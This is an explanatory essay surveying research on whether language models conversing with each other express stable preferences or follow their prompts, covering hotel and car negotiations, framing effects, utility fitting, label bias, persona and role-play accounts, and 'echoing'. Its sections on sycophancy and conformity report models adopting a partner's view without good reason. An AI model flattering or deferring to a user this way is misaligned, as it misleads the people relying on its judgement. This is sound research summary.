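# Do language models in conversation with each other express stable preferences or follow the human prompt?

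## What happens when two language models talk, and what would count as a preference

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and most of their conversations are with people. Developers can also connect two models so that each answers the other, for instance to bargain on behalf of customers. The transcripts read like conversations between people who want things. Researchers do not yet know how far the words express preferences of the models and how far they follow from instructions that a person wrote beforehand.

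*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a conversation in which two models negotiate a hotel booking. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 acts for the guest and OpenAI's GPT-4o for the hotel. The hotel's model offers a room with a king bed and a city view for $170 a night, or a room with breakfast for $200. The guest's model replies that $170 strains its budget and asks for a lower price or free breakfast. The hotel's model then offers the first room with breakfast for $175. The guest's model accepts, saying the view and breakfast are "exactly what I was hoping for".

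The instructions help show whether either model wanted this deal. The guest-side prompt that Shekkizhar and colleagues print for the hotel setting specifies a king bed and Wi-Fi, lists breakfast as a welcome extra and sets a limit of 150 dollars. Its scoring rule subtracts one point for every dollar over the limit and adds five for the Wi-Fi and three for an extra. If that prompt governed this run, the hope for breakfast came from a line that a person wrote, but the hope for a view did not, since the prompt never mentions one. Accepting the deal also went slightly against the scoring rule, because the deal scores minus 17 and the same room at 170 dollars without breakfast would have scored minus 15. Perhaps the model tends to close deals whatever the score. But the prompt also gives it the task of booking a room and flexibility on price, which might explain the acceptance just as well, and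 one transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How the conversation runs

Nothing passes between the two models except text. An ordinary program carries the messages back and forth, roughly as follows.

1. A person writes a system prompt for each side, meaning instructions that come before the conversation and tell the model what role, task or style to adopt. In the hotel case each prompt holds an identity, a set of objectives and a private scoring rule, and neither side sees the other's.
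2. Someone supplies a first message. In the protocol of *The Geometry of Dialogue* (2025), both models get the same system prompt, and the program picks a first speaker at random and credits it with a fixed opening line.
3. The program hands that message to the other model. Chat models work with a template that has two labelled slots, which *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes as the "user" and "assistant" role headers. The incoming message goes into the user slot, and the model writes the text for the assistant slot.
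4. The program takes this reply and puts it into the user slot of the first model, which answers in turn.
5. The exchange goes on until a stopping rule ends it. In the hotel case either side can call a tool that closes the conversation, and the program cuts it off in any event once each side has answered twelve times.

Each model therefore receives a different version of the same conversation, in which it is the assistant and its partner is the user, even when the partner is another program with opposing goals. Nothing in the format identifies the "user" as a machine unless the system prompt does.

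A person decides which models to pair, what each side is supposed to achieve, who speaks first, what tools are available, and when to stop. Some of these decisions are easy to overlook in the transcript. The hotel prompts tell both sides to be "conversational and friendly", so a friendly tone is not evidence of a friendly disposition. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) uses no negotiation task, only a seed sentence and 25 rounds of replies, but it caps each message at 50 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model handles as units), which leaves little room to develop an argument. Researchers also choose which conversations to analyse. Shekkizhar and colleagues, looking for models that slip out of their roles, examined only the conversations that had ended in a completed transaction.

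### The notation

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, give a compact way of writing all this down. Slightly simplified, it is

mₜ ~ π_θ( · | q, R, L, c, hₜ )

The message at turn t is mₜ, and the sign ~ means that the program draws it at random from a probability distribution. That distribution is the model, π_θ, where θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training has set and that stay the same during the conversation. To the right of the bar stands everything the distribution depends on in this particular exchange: the topic q, the speaker's role R (including its relation to the partner), any added background L such as a past favour, the audience c, and the history hₜ of messages so far. After each turn the program appends the new message,

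hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ‖ mₜ

and the other side speaks. Only messages meant for the partner enter the history, so researchers can also collect off-the-record answers without disturbing the conversation.

The question is how much of what a model says comes from θ, which it carries from one conversation to the next, and how much comes from the items to the right of the bar. The two are harder to separate than the formula suggests, because the history contains the model's own earlier messages. A phrase in the system prompt therefore affects the model's tenth reply both directly and through its nine earlier replies. This is why Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues compare whole conversations, rather than single messages, when they change the background L. Human decisions also shape θ, because people trained the model.

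### Characters, flattery and group pressure

That training has two main phases, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as novels, interviews and forum arguments continue. To do this well, it has to learn how a wide range of people talk and what they are likely to want. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want, such as helpfulness and accuracy. The result is an assistant personality that the model shows when it isn't playing another role. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls it the "default Assistant persona".

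A system prompt can assign a model a character other than its default one. The model then role-plays, producing what fits the assigned character whether or not the default character would say it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains why this comes easily to a text predictor. The prompt works like the opening of a play script. It announces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such a speaker would say next. (The paper also argues that all model speech is role play, including the default character's, which is a much larger claim.) The guest's model is role-playing in the narrow sense when it calls 170 dollars a strain on its budget, since it has no budget.

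Sycophancy means adopting or praising a view because the other party holds it, without a reason that bears on whether the view is right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition suits questions of fact but is of little use in bargaining, where there is often no true answer. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs no answer key. It requires a cue from the user, a shift in the reply toward that cue, and a resulting loss of what they call epistemic integrity, as when the model drops a needed caveat or builds on a premise without examining it. Agreement alone does not meet the test, nor does a change of mind based on new evidence. If the hotel side had only insisted that 170 was a fair price,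 and the guest side had then praised the price, that would plausibly be sycophancy. But the hotel side added a breakfast, which gave the guest side a reason to reconsider.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, locate the fault in sycophancy in giving an assertion more weight than the evidence available at the time warrants, whether or not the claim later proves correct. They also point out that a user is both a source of claims and the audience for the reply. A model might give in because it treats the claim as evidence or because of who will read the answer, and it could write the same sentence in either case.

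Conformity means taking up a position because a group holds it, so the term matters only once more than two models take part. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard. Informational conformity means following others because they may know better, while normative conformity means following them to be accepted or to avoid conflict. To test for normative conformity, the researchers place a model in an imaginary meeting of twenty that votes on whether to display an apple or a banana, a question with no correct answer, and vary conditions such as whether the ballot carries names. Their prompt also gives the model its starting opinion ("Your current private preference is: Apple"), so one should be slow to conclude that a model that changes its vote has given up a preference of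 its own.

### What would count as the model's own preference

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose one thing over another, partly to avoid the question of whether a model is conscious or feels pleasure. The observer's question about wanting the hotel deal can be read the same way, as a question about what the model is disposed to choose. The paper also separates stated preferences, which are what a model says it favours, from revealed preferences, which are what it picks when it then has to carry out its choice.

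A model has a stable preference if it tends to make the same choice even when details irrelevant to the merits of the options change. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ask models to pick between investments that differ in expected return and risk. The order of the list should not affect the choice, and adding a third investment that is plainly worse should not change how strongly a model prefers one of the other two. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies the same idea to labels. If a model's choice flips when options a and b are renamed x and y, the model is responding to surface form rather than expressing a preference.

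Some changes give a model good reason to behave differently. If the guest's limit rises from 150 to 200 dollars, the model acting for the guest should accept more offers, and doing so is not evidence against a stable preference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models state which of two countries they prefer. One experiment paraphrases the instructions and holds everything else fixed, which makes it a clean test of stability. The study also varies whether the preference appears in a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, and it is arguable whether that change should matter. A human writer would change tone between these settings, but we would hardly expect them to change their favourite country. Whether a preference counts as stable therefore depends on a prior judgement about which changes ought to matter, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

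Repeating one prompt is no substitute for changing it. A model assigns each possible next token a score u, and a setting called temperature, τ, governs how strongly the program favours high scores:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Suppose a model can answer only "accept" or "reject", and "accept" scores 0.2 higher. At a temperature of 1, the model accepts 55% of the time. At 0.1, the setting Shekkizhar and colleagues used for models without a separate reasoning stage, it accepts 88% of the time, and at 0.02 almost always. A hundred identical answers may therefore come from a very small difference in scores, which another wording could reverse. Conversely, a model that accepts about 70% of the time under every wording has a stable tendency, even though its answers vary.

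A position is sincere, in the functional sense, if a model keeps it when audience, wording and pressure change, and if it guides the model's choices when the model has to act. Stability under rewording is not enough, because a model could praise cooperation however the question is worded and still defect whenever it has to make a concrete decision.

An invented example shows how one might separate the model's influence from the prompt's. Models X and Y each receive the same deal many times, under two wordings that mean the same thing. The figures are the shares of runs in which each model accepts.

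| Case | Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 80% | 75% |
| First | Y | 30% | 25% |
| Second | X | 80% | 30% |
| Second | Y | 75% | 25% |

In the first case, changing the model moves the acceptance rate by 50 points and changing the wording moves it by 5, so the model accounts for about 99% of the variance among the four rates. In the second case, the wording moves the rate by 50 points and the model by 5. Someone who tested only X under the first wording would get 80% in both cases and could not tell them apart.

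Even the first case doesn't prove that X likes the deal, because X may say yes to most things. One could check this by rephrasing the question so that "no" means taking the deal. Comparing models can also miss a preference they share. If X and Y both accepted 90% of the time under both wordings, the comparison would show no difference, but both might have the same firm preference. Two wordings are also a small sample of the ways to ask the question.

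Real results will mostly fall between the two cases, so "stable" and "shaped by the prompt" are matters of degree. A model may, for example, rank two options in the same order under every wording while the strength of its preference varies. Both descriptions can also be true at once. Suppose that X accepts 80% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the second, while Y does the reverse, and that only the first wording mentions a deadline. The average acceptance rate is then 55% for each model and for each wording, so predicting whether a model will accept requires knowing both. The deadline makes X more likely to accept and Y less likely. If X reacts to deadlines in the same way when it buys cars or negotiates a salary, that reaction is a stable trait of X, even though the person who writes the prompt decides whether to mention a deadline.

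## How far a single model's choices change with the wording of the question

When a model changes position during a negotiation, we learn little about its partner if a new wording would have changed the model's answer anyway. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, measured the effect of wording alone on 82 models from 11 families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The models answered in fresh sessions, with no system prompt and no partner. The question describes a vote between Option A and Option B in which people who vote for B die if B gets too little support. Wang and Zhang worded it in two ways and asked every model each version 20 times, which gave 3,280 answers.

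One version, the individual wording, begins with the statement that every living human must choose A or B. If "you" choose A, you survive, and if you choose B and fewer than half of people do the same, you die. The other version, the collective wording, gives the results for groups. If more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, "everyone will survive". In both versions, the model is then asked what it would choose if it were a living person.

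Under the individual wording, the models chose B in 70 of 1,640 answers, or 4.3%. Under the collective wording, they chose it in 1,128 of 1,640, or 68.8%. Without the 264 answers that avoided the choice, the shares are 4.5% and 76.5%. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The 14 Claude models never chose B under the individual wording and never chose A under the collective one, though they avoided the question about a quarter of the time. Only the DeepSeek family changed little, from 25% to 35%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

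### Whether the two wordings are equivalent

Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent, and their table shows the same outcome under both for every combination of vote and result. The wording of the versions gives less information than the table. The outcomes below are based only on what each version states outright.

| Your vote and the result | Individual wording | Collective wording |
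|---|---|---|
| A, and most people choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| A, and most people choose B | You survive | Everyone survives |
| B, and most people choose B | Not stated | Everyone survives |
| B, and most people choose A | You die | B voters die |
| A, and the vote is tied | You survive | Not stated |
| B, and the vote is tied | Not stated | Not stated |

Most readers will fill the gaps as Wang and Zhang intended, except for the tie, but each wording omits a fact that favours the option models then tend to avoid. In the intended game, A is always safe, and the only reason to choose B is to protect other people who choose it. The individual wording leaves out that a majority for B saves its voters, and the collective wording leaves out that A voters survive when A wins. Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore come from missing information rather than from framing in the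 strict sense, which means describing the same options in different words. Listing every outcome in both wordings would help separate the two effects, but Wang and Zhang tested only these texts.

The gap may also look larger than it is because Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1. If a model chose B 4% of the time under one wording and 96% under another at that temperature, the same scores would give 42% and 58% at a temperature of 1. The change inside a given model could be much larger than that, but we can't determine it from the percentages. The 20 repeats add little information at such a low temperature, so the study's breadth comes from its 82 models.

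Reasoning before the answer seems to shrink the effect. When the wording changed, the share of answers choosing B rose from 5.4% to 81.1% without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25.4% with it. Wang and Zhang describe this comparison as exploratory, and since the two sets of answers differ greatly in size, they may also come from different mixes of models. But a smaller effect makes sense, because working through the outcomes would show that A is the safe vote under either wording. Wang and Zhang also suggest that isolation makes models more sensitive to wording than they would be if they could communicate, but they ran no condition with communication to test this.

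### From many choices to one scale

A single choice can't show whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, so researchers ask it many either-or questions and check whether the answers fit on one scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, a rise in interest rates or an asteroid devastating Earth. The model reads two descriptions, labelled A and B, and has to answer with one letter. Their program usually asks each question ten times, then swaps the two descriptions and asks again. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the program concentrates on pairs where the model's preference still looks close and that involve outcomes with few comparisons so far.

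The next step is to give every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because the answers vary, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of an outcome o as a random quantity with a mean μ(o) and a variance σ²(o). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%.

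In an invented example, a model chooses between a horse, a kayak and ten dollars, and every variance is one half, so the square root equals 1. The model picks the horse over the kayak 69% of the time. Since Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the horse's mean must be 0.5 above the kayak's. The model also picks the kayak over the money 84% of the time, which puts the kayak's mean 1.0 above the money's. If we set the money at 0, the kayak is at 1.0 and the horse at 1.5. We haven't yet asked the model to choose between the horse and the money, but these means predict that it will pick the horse 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) is about 0.93. If the result is near 93%, one scale describes all three choices. But if the model picks the money over the horse 70% of the time, its choices form a cycle (horse over kayak, kayak over money, money over horse), and no three means can reproduce them.

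Preferences are transitive if they contain no circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three comparisons are circular. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. All 23 models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date, though the trend with size suggests that newer models would do at least as well.

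Transitivity alone is weak evidence of a preference, because a program that always picked the longer description would also choose transitively. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with seven languages, deliberate typing errors, several phrasings of the question, different labels for the options, and long software logs placed before the question. The utilities correlated strongly across all these changes, which is evidence that the rankings are not an accident of one prompt. However, the correlation can be high even if many close choices flip, because the outcomes differ so much that almost any phrasing will leave the asteroid near the bottom.

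Results from GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are newer and more mixed. Both models chose between twelve tasks, which ranged from designing a deep-sea creature to planning the sabotage of nuclear plants and included "do nothing" and "do anything you like". The questions used five templates to reduce the influence of any one phrasing, and doing nothing counted as zero on the scale. Each task's score had the same sign in both models, whether they answered freely or filled in a form that allowed only the two tasks on offer as answers. But the size of the scores differed substantially between the two answer formats, partly because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could answer freely.

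The two models also chose between sequences of two tasks. If the scores measure something real, a sequence should score about as much as its two tasks added together. This is a stricter test than a good fit to the choices between single tasks, because those choices include no sequences. The sums correlated with the sequence scores, but imperfectly. Haiku 4.5 ranked many single tasks above doing nothing, but ranked sequences of those same tasks below it. If the scores added up, two tasks that each rank above doing nothing would also rank above it as a sequence. Perhaps the model prefers less work, or it may have read the longer question differently. Neither model had to carry out the tasks it picked, so the choices had no consequences.

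### When the label decides

Older and smaller models often failed much simpler checks. In *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024) gave 19 open models three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points and rotated the labels, the values and the order. Only a few models consistently rated the options with more points as better. Smaller models tended to follow the labels, and this tendency weakened as model size increased.

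Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, show how such a habit can look like a set of values. They repeated an earlier study by Takemoto in which models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Using 50,000 scenarios, they got almost the same results as Takemoto for Llama 2 7B, which appeared to favour larger groups, older people, fit people and men. They then changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now either gave an invalid answer or chose (B) almost every time, and nearly all its apparent values reversed.

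The reversal came from an imbalance in the scenarios. In those that pitted a larger group against a smaller one, Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and Case 2 did so 2,086 times. A program that always chose Case 1 would therefore have spared the larger group 75% of the time, and one that always chose Case 2 would have seemed to favour smaller groups. The same imbalance linked Case 1 to older people, fit people and men. Averaging over 50,000 scenarios could not correct for the imbalance because it was present throughout the set.

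After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some larger models still showed fairly consistent preferences, but their individual answers changed with the form of the prompt. Turning the instruction to reply with one word into a question changed 69% of Llama 2 7B's answers and 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Replacing the case labels with letters changed 53% and 20%, respectively. Some of these changes would happen even with an identical prompt, since Oh and Demberg sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6 and many of the dilemmas are close. The results show that a large sample doesn't remove the effect of labels if labels and content vary together. Since these models are again from 2023 and 2024, the results don't show that today's large models follow labels as closely as Llama 2 did.

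### What averaging recovers and what it can create

Mazeika and colleagues also found order effects. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose one letter. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money. It picked the car in both orders when the sum was 1,000 dollars, and the money in both orders when it was 10,000 dollars. At 3,000 dollars, where a buyer might find the two about equally good, it answered "A" in both orders. Averaging over the two orders turns such a case into a 50–50 tie, and they report that utilities fitted to the averages predict held-out choices markedly better.

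Averaging the results from both orders can show which option the model prefers, even if it has a habit of answering "A". Suppose the real difference in score between x and y is d, and the habit adds b to it when x comes first and subtracts b when x comes second. With the variances from the horse example, the model picks x with probability Φ(d + b) in the first order and Φ(d − b) in the second. The average of the two is above 50% exactly when d is above zero, however strong the habit is. For d = 0.5 and b = 2, the model picks x 99% of the time when it comes first and 7% when it comes second, which averages to 53%. Without the habit, x would win 69% of the time, so the average correctly favors x but understates its lead.

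This works because swapping two options produces exact opposites, but different phrasings of a question have no such symmetry. Wang and Zhang's two results average 36.6% for Option B, which doesn't describe the models' behaviour under either wording. If a researcher added two more questions in the collective style and got 68.8% on both, the average would rise to 52.7%, and the models' apparent preference would switch from A to B because the mix of questions had changed.

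The answer format can matter as much as the phrasing. By fitting a curve to choices about different numbers of people, Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country GPT-4o treats as equal to one life in another. The curve is

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

for N lives in country X. In the simplest case, one sets the utility of N American lives equal to that of one Japanese life and solves for N, which gives

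N = exp( (b_Japan − b_US) / a_US )

The estimate was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o a simpler version of the question, asking it to compare one person from each of two countries on a rating scale. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

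Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice, and that models construct such answers for each question. But a forced choice could also reveal a small existing leaning, like that of a person who claims to like two wines equally but picks the same one most evenings. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny having any such ranking if asked outright. Post-training could well teach a model to decline comparisons between nationalities without removing the leaning. When the choice is between one life and one other, an answer of "No preference" is therefore consistent with either having no leaning or having a small one.

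Offering GPT-4o unequal numbers of lives would distinguish these explanations. For example, it could be asked to choose between five American lives and one Japanese life, with "No preference" still available. If it values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should pick the Japanese life. If it values all lives equally, it should pick the five Americans. If it still answers "No preference", it is probably declining to compare lives, and the ten-to-one exchange rate would not describe its choices when that option is available.

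Utilities fitted under some wordings and formats can be tested by whether they predict choices under others. A sharper test is whether the model still switches from one option to the other at about the same point. GPT-4o switched from the car to the money somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. If it switches in the same range in a different language, with other labels and with a neutral option available, averaging has revealed a real tendency. The tendency is a product of the averaging if the switching point varies widely or disappears. Mazeika and colleagues' correlations across wordings partly test this, but adding a neutral option or rewording the question to draw attention to different people is a harder test than changing labels or introducing typing errors.

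A model may have a stable tendency in one area and hardly any in another. Khan and colleagues also had models compare cover letters that differed in cultural style. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach shifted its ratings of long-term versus short-term orientation much more than its ratings of attitudes to hierarchy.

### Comparison with people

Human choices also change with wording. Wang and Zhang build on work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point, so two descriptions of the same choice can produce opposite preferences. Wang and Zhang had no human participants, so we can't tell whether people would shift by less than 64.5 points. It would be natural for people to shift too, given the gaps in the two texts.

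Khan and colleagues compare models with people, though only on survey opinions. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for words instead of a number, often moved a model's average answer by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries. This sets the effect of format on models against the effect of nationality on people, whose survey answers also depend on format. Tjuatja and colleagues, cited by Oh and Demberg, make a closer comparison. They found that models changed their answers significantly in response to typing errors and scrambled letters, which hardly affect people. So models may react as people do to a description that draws attention to other people's survival, but reacting to the letter in front of an option as strongly as Llama 2 did looks less human.

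### How much inconsistency a desire can survive

People show framing effects too, and we usually still take them to have desires. Interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, gives a reason. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This depends on the overall pattern of the system's behaviour. They note that the view requires neither consciousness nor a particular internal state behind each desire. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act when they examine whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

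Under interpretationism, no fixed number of contradictory answers rules out a desire, as long as the desire explains the behaviour better than rival explanations do. When the options in the self-driving scenarios had letter labels, Llama 2 picked the second option in nearly all its valid answers, and a concern for small groups or young people explains nothing further. For GPT-4o and the car, a preference for the more valuable option explains the answers at 1,000 and at 10,000 dollars, while "it picks A" does not. The odd answers at 3,000 dollars are only weak evidence against that preference.

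The vote is harder to judge. The Claude models might want to protect whoever the question mentions, a stable desire that would produce opposite votes under the two wordings. But someone can invent such a desire after the fact for any pair of results. The explanation does more than describe the data only if it also predicts the vote under a third wording, such as one that mentions the voter's children. So an interpretationist and an experimenter worried about averaging both need the preference to predict answers to questions that nobody used to infer it.

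Consistent choices do not show whether a preference belongs to the model or to a character named in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues also gave a model their forced choices after adding one sentence that told it that it was a particular politician. The resulting utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. The same model can therefore produce orderly but very different rankings depending on which character the prompt names.

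## What an assigned role does to a model's statements, and when the role breaks down

When Mazeika and colleagues had a model play a politician, it answered one question at a time. In a conversation, a model has to keep playing the politician or the hotel guest while a partner replies and the transcript grows, and models don't always manage it. Some start to talk like their partner, which suggests that they have no firm position. Others drift back to the views they express without a role, which suggests that they held those views even while playing one.

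### Two accounts of who is speaking

Shanahan and colleagues compare a model to an actor who improvises rather than one who knows the character from a script. They argue that a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new line narrows the range. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A player asks the model to think of an object, questions it, and eventually gives up, and the model then names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. They argue that roles work the same way. The prompt describes a character in a few lines, and the conversation then extends or overwrites that description.

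On this account, the underlying model has no preferences of its own, not even simulated ones. But Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models, which have only been pre-trained, while the assistants that negotiate and debate have also had extensive post-training.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, start from much the same picture and add an account of post-training. Pre-training leaves the model with a probability distribution over characters. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about the assistant, making characters who would give that answer more probable and the others less so. The result is a distribution over versions of the assistant, which the text of a conversation can shift further. Marks and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that training installs one fixed personality.

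Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how that shift could happen:

P(k | h) ∝ P(k) · P(h | k)

Here k is a character and h is the conversation so far. P(k) is the initial probability of the character, given the training and the system prompt, and P(h | k) is the probability that this character would produce this conversation. In an invented example, the system prompt makes a hotel guest 99 times as probable as a hotel clerk, but each message the model writes contains a phrase that is three times as likely to come from a clerk. After four messages the odds are 99 to 81 in favour of the guest. After the fifth they are 99 to 243, so the clerk is now more probable. Real models need not calculate anything like this, but the example shows how a model could keep a role for several turns and then lose it without any single message causing the change.

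Both accounts predict that a model told to play a buyer will mostly talk like a buyer, but they suggest it will make different mistakes. If the conversation alone shapes the role, the model should drift towards whatever kind of scene the conversation has come to resemble. A buyer would pick up sales talk from a salesman, a critic who keeps getting good replies would change his mind, and an opponent would soften or grow bitter depending on how the argument was going. If post-training has made one set of traits far more probable than the rest, the mistakes should lean the same way whatever the role and whoever the partner. The buyer would become too obliging, the critic too kind, and the opponent would end up defending what the assistant would have said without a role.

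Neither paper works through these cases, and the accounts overlap so much that one failure will rarely decide between them. Marks and colleagues even allow for one character playing another. An assistant playing a buyer could be a faithful actor, who sets his own aims aside while in character, or an unfaithful one, who lets them show, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors.

### The character and the story around it

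A role also comes with a setting, which has its own effects. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) compares the two using three text games with almost the same structure. In the first, a student investigates a disease outbreak on an island; in the second, a support engineer traces a computer fault; and in the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a mansion. Every game has four stages, six locations and the same four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to someone, running a test, and moving. The model can use each source of information once per stage, and between stages the program clears everything from the model's memory except its last answer.

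Wang and colleagues wrote ten personas of about 80 words each, describing ways of learning, such as careful reading or a preference for conversation. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B played seven scenarios of each game three times with every persona, which makes 1,890 sessions. For each kind of action, the researchers then calculated how much of the variation went with the story and how much with the persona:

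η² = (variation between the averages for that factor) / (total variation)

For reading, talking and testing, the story explained between 5 and 31 times as much variance as the persona. The only exception among the four actions was moving, in Llama, where the persona explained 25% of the variance and the story 21%. GPT-4o's averages differed widely between stories.

| Share of GPT-4o's actions | Disease | Computer fault | Theft |
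|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Testing | 6% | 7% | 19% |

All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the theft game. The names of the actions don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers replaced them with meaningless codes in 21 further sessions, GPT-4o talked more in the disease game, 52% of the time instead of 31%. Direct orders only partly overrode the story's effect. Telling a model to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type usually increased that type's share, but the size of the increase varied by game, and the order to run tests made no measurable difference in the mansion.

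Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn stereotypes from their training text, such as doctors who consult and engineers who read manuals, and that these stereotypes mostly don't help. The evidence that they don't help is mixed. Talking more in the disease game was associated with failure for GPT-4o but with success for Llama, and reading more in the computer game was associated with success for all three models. The reading result also raises a doubt about the design. If reading helps more in one game than in another, the games differ in more than their story, and some of the "stereotyped" behaviour may be sensible.

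In the disease game, Llama's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on its persona. But the personas' effects on behaviour hardly carried over from one game to another. A program trained to recognise the ten personas by their behaviour in one game identified them correctly in another 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

A persona seems to carry over better from one game to another when its wording is concrete. One persona "prefers learning through conversation", and Wang and colleagues rewrote it in abstract terms that kept the attitude but dropped words such as "conversation". The average correlation between its behaviour in different games, measured relative to the other personas, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. They describe this as a 95% drop, though the correlation was weak to begin with. A second persona's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37 after a similar rewrite, but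 elsewhere the paper gives that persona's correlation in the same model as about zero, so the result needs checking.

The story mattered more than the character in these games. The ratio may not hold in a negotiation, where a buyer has a budget to defend and a second model argues back. A learning style gave the models nothing to defend, and they had no opponent arguing with them. Still, a hotel prompt includes a story as well as a role, so some of what looks like a model's own way of bargaining may be what people usually do in texts about booking hotels. That fits the role-play account and would also explain why models from different developers behave alike.

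### When the guest starts to talk like the hotel

Shekkizhar and colleagues gave their models both a role and something to defend. They call it echoing when a model abandons its assigned identity and talks or decides as its partner would. They tested 22 combinations of model and reasoning effort as the customer and paired each with three seller models, for 66 configurations. In more than 2,500 conversations, the models booked hotel rooms, traded cars, bought industrial supplies, or acted as patient and doctor. GPT-4o read the completed conversations and marked the first message, if any, that didn't fit the speaker's role.

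One of the failures is a hotel booking in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acts for the guest and GPT-5 for the hotel. The printed part begins with the hotel's model offering a king room with breakfast and late checkout for $145, and adding that it could go down to $140 if the guest confirms at once. The guest's model accepts the $140 price and gives its name as John Smith. The hotel's model confirms the booking and lists the dates, room and price. Both models have stayed in role up to this point, but the guest's model then replies as if it were the hotel. It writes "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeats the reservation details, says it looks forward to welcoming him to the hotel, and offers further help.

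The slip is complete, but it didn't affect the guest's deal because the booking had already gone through. If the printed scoring rule applied to this run, the deal was worth plus 21 to the guest's side, far better than the minus 17 of the $175 booking, which Shekkizhar and colleagues present as an example of successful role maintenance. In one of their car sales, the customer's model slips into the salesman's role in the middle of the bargaining. The dealer has asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera, and the customer's model says it can include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's model agrees, which saves the customer $1,000. Echoing can hurt the side that does it, but a model can also speak in the wrong role and still get a good deal, and the echoing rate mainly measures which role the model speaks in.

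Echoing rates vary widely between models. In the three commercial domains, GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64% to 73%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Size doesn't explain the differences, as the small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in only 11.5% of its commercial conversations. All of these models are at least a year old, so these rates show a range of behaviour but may not hold for current models.

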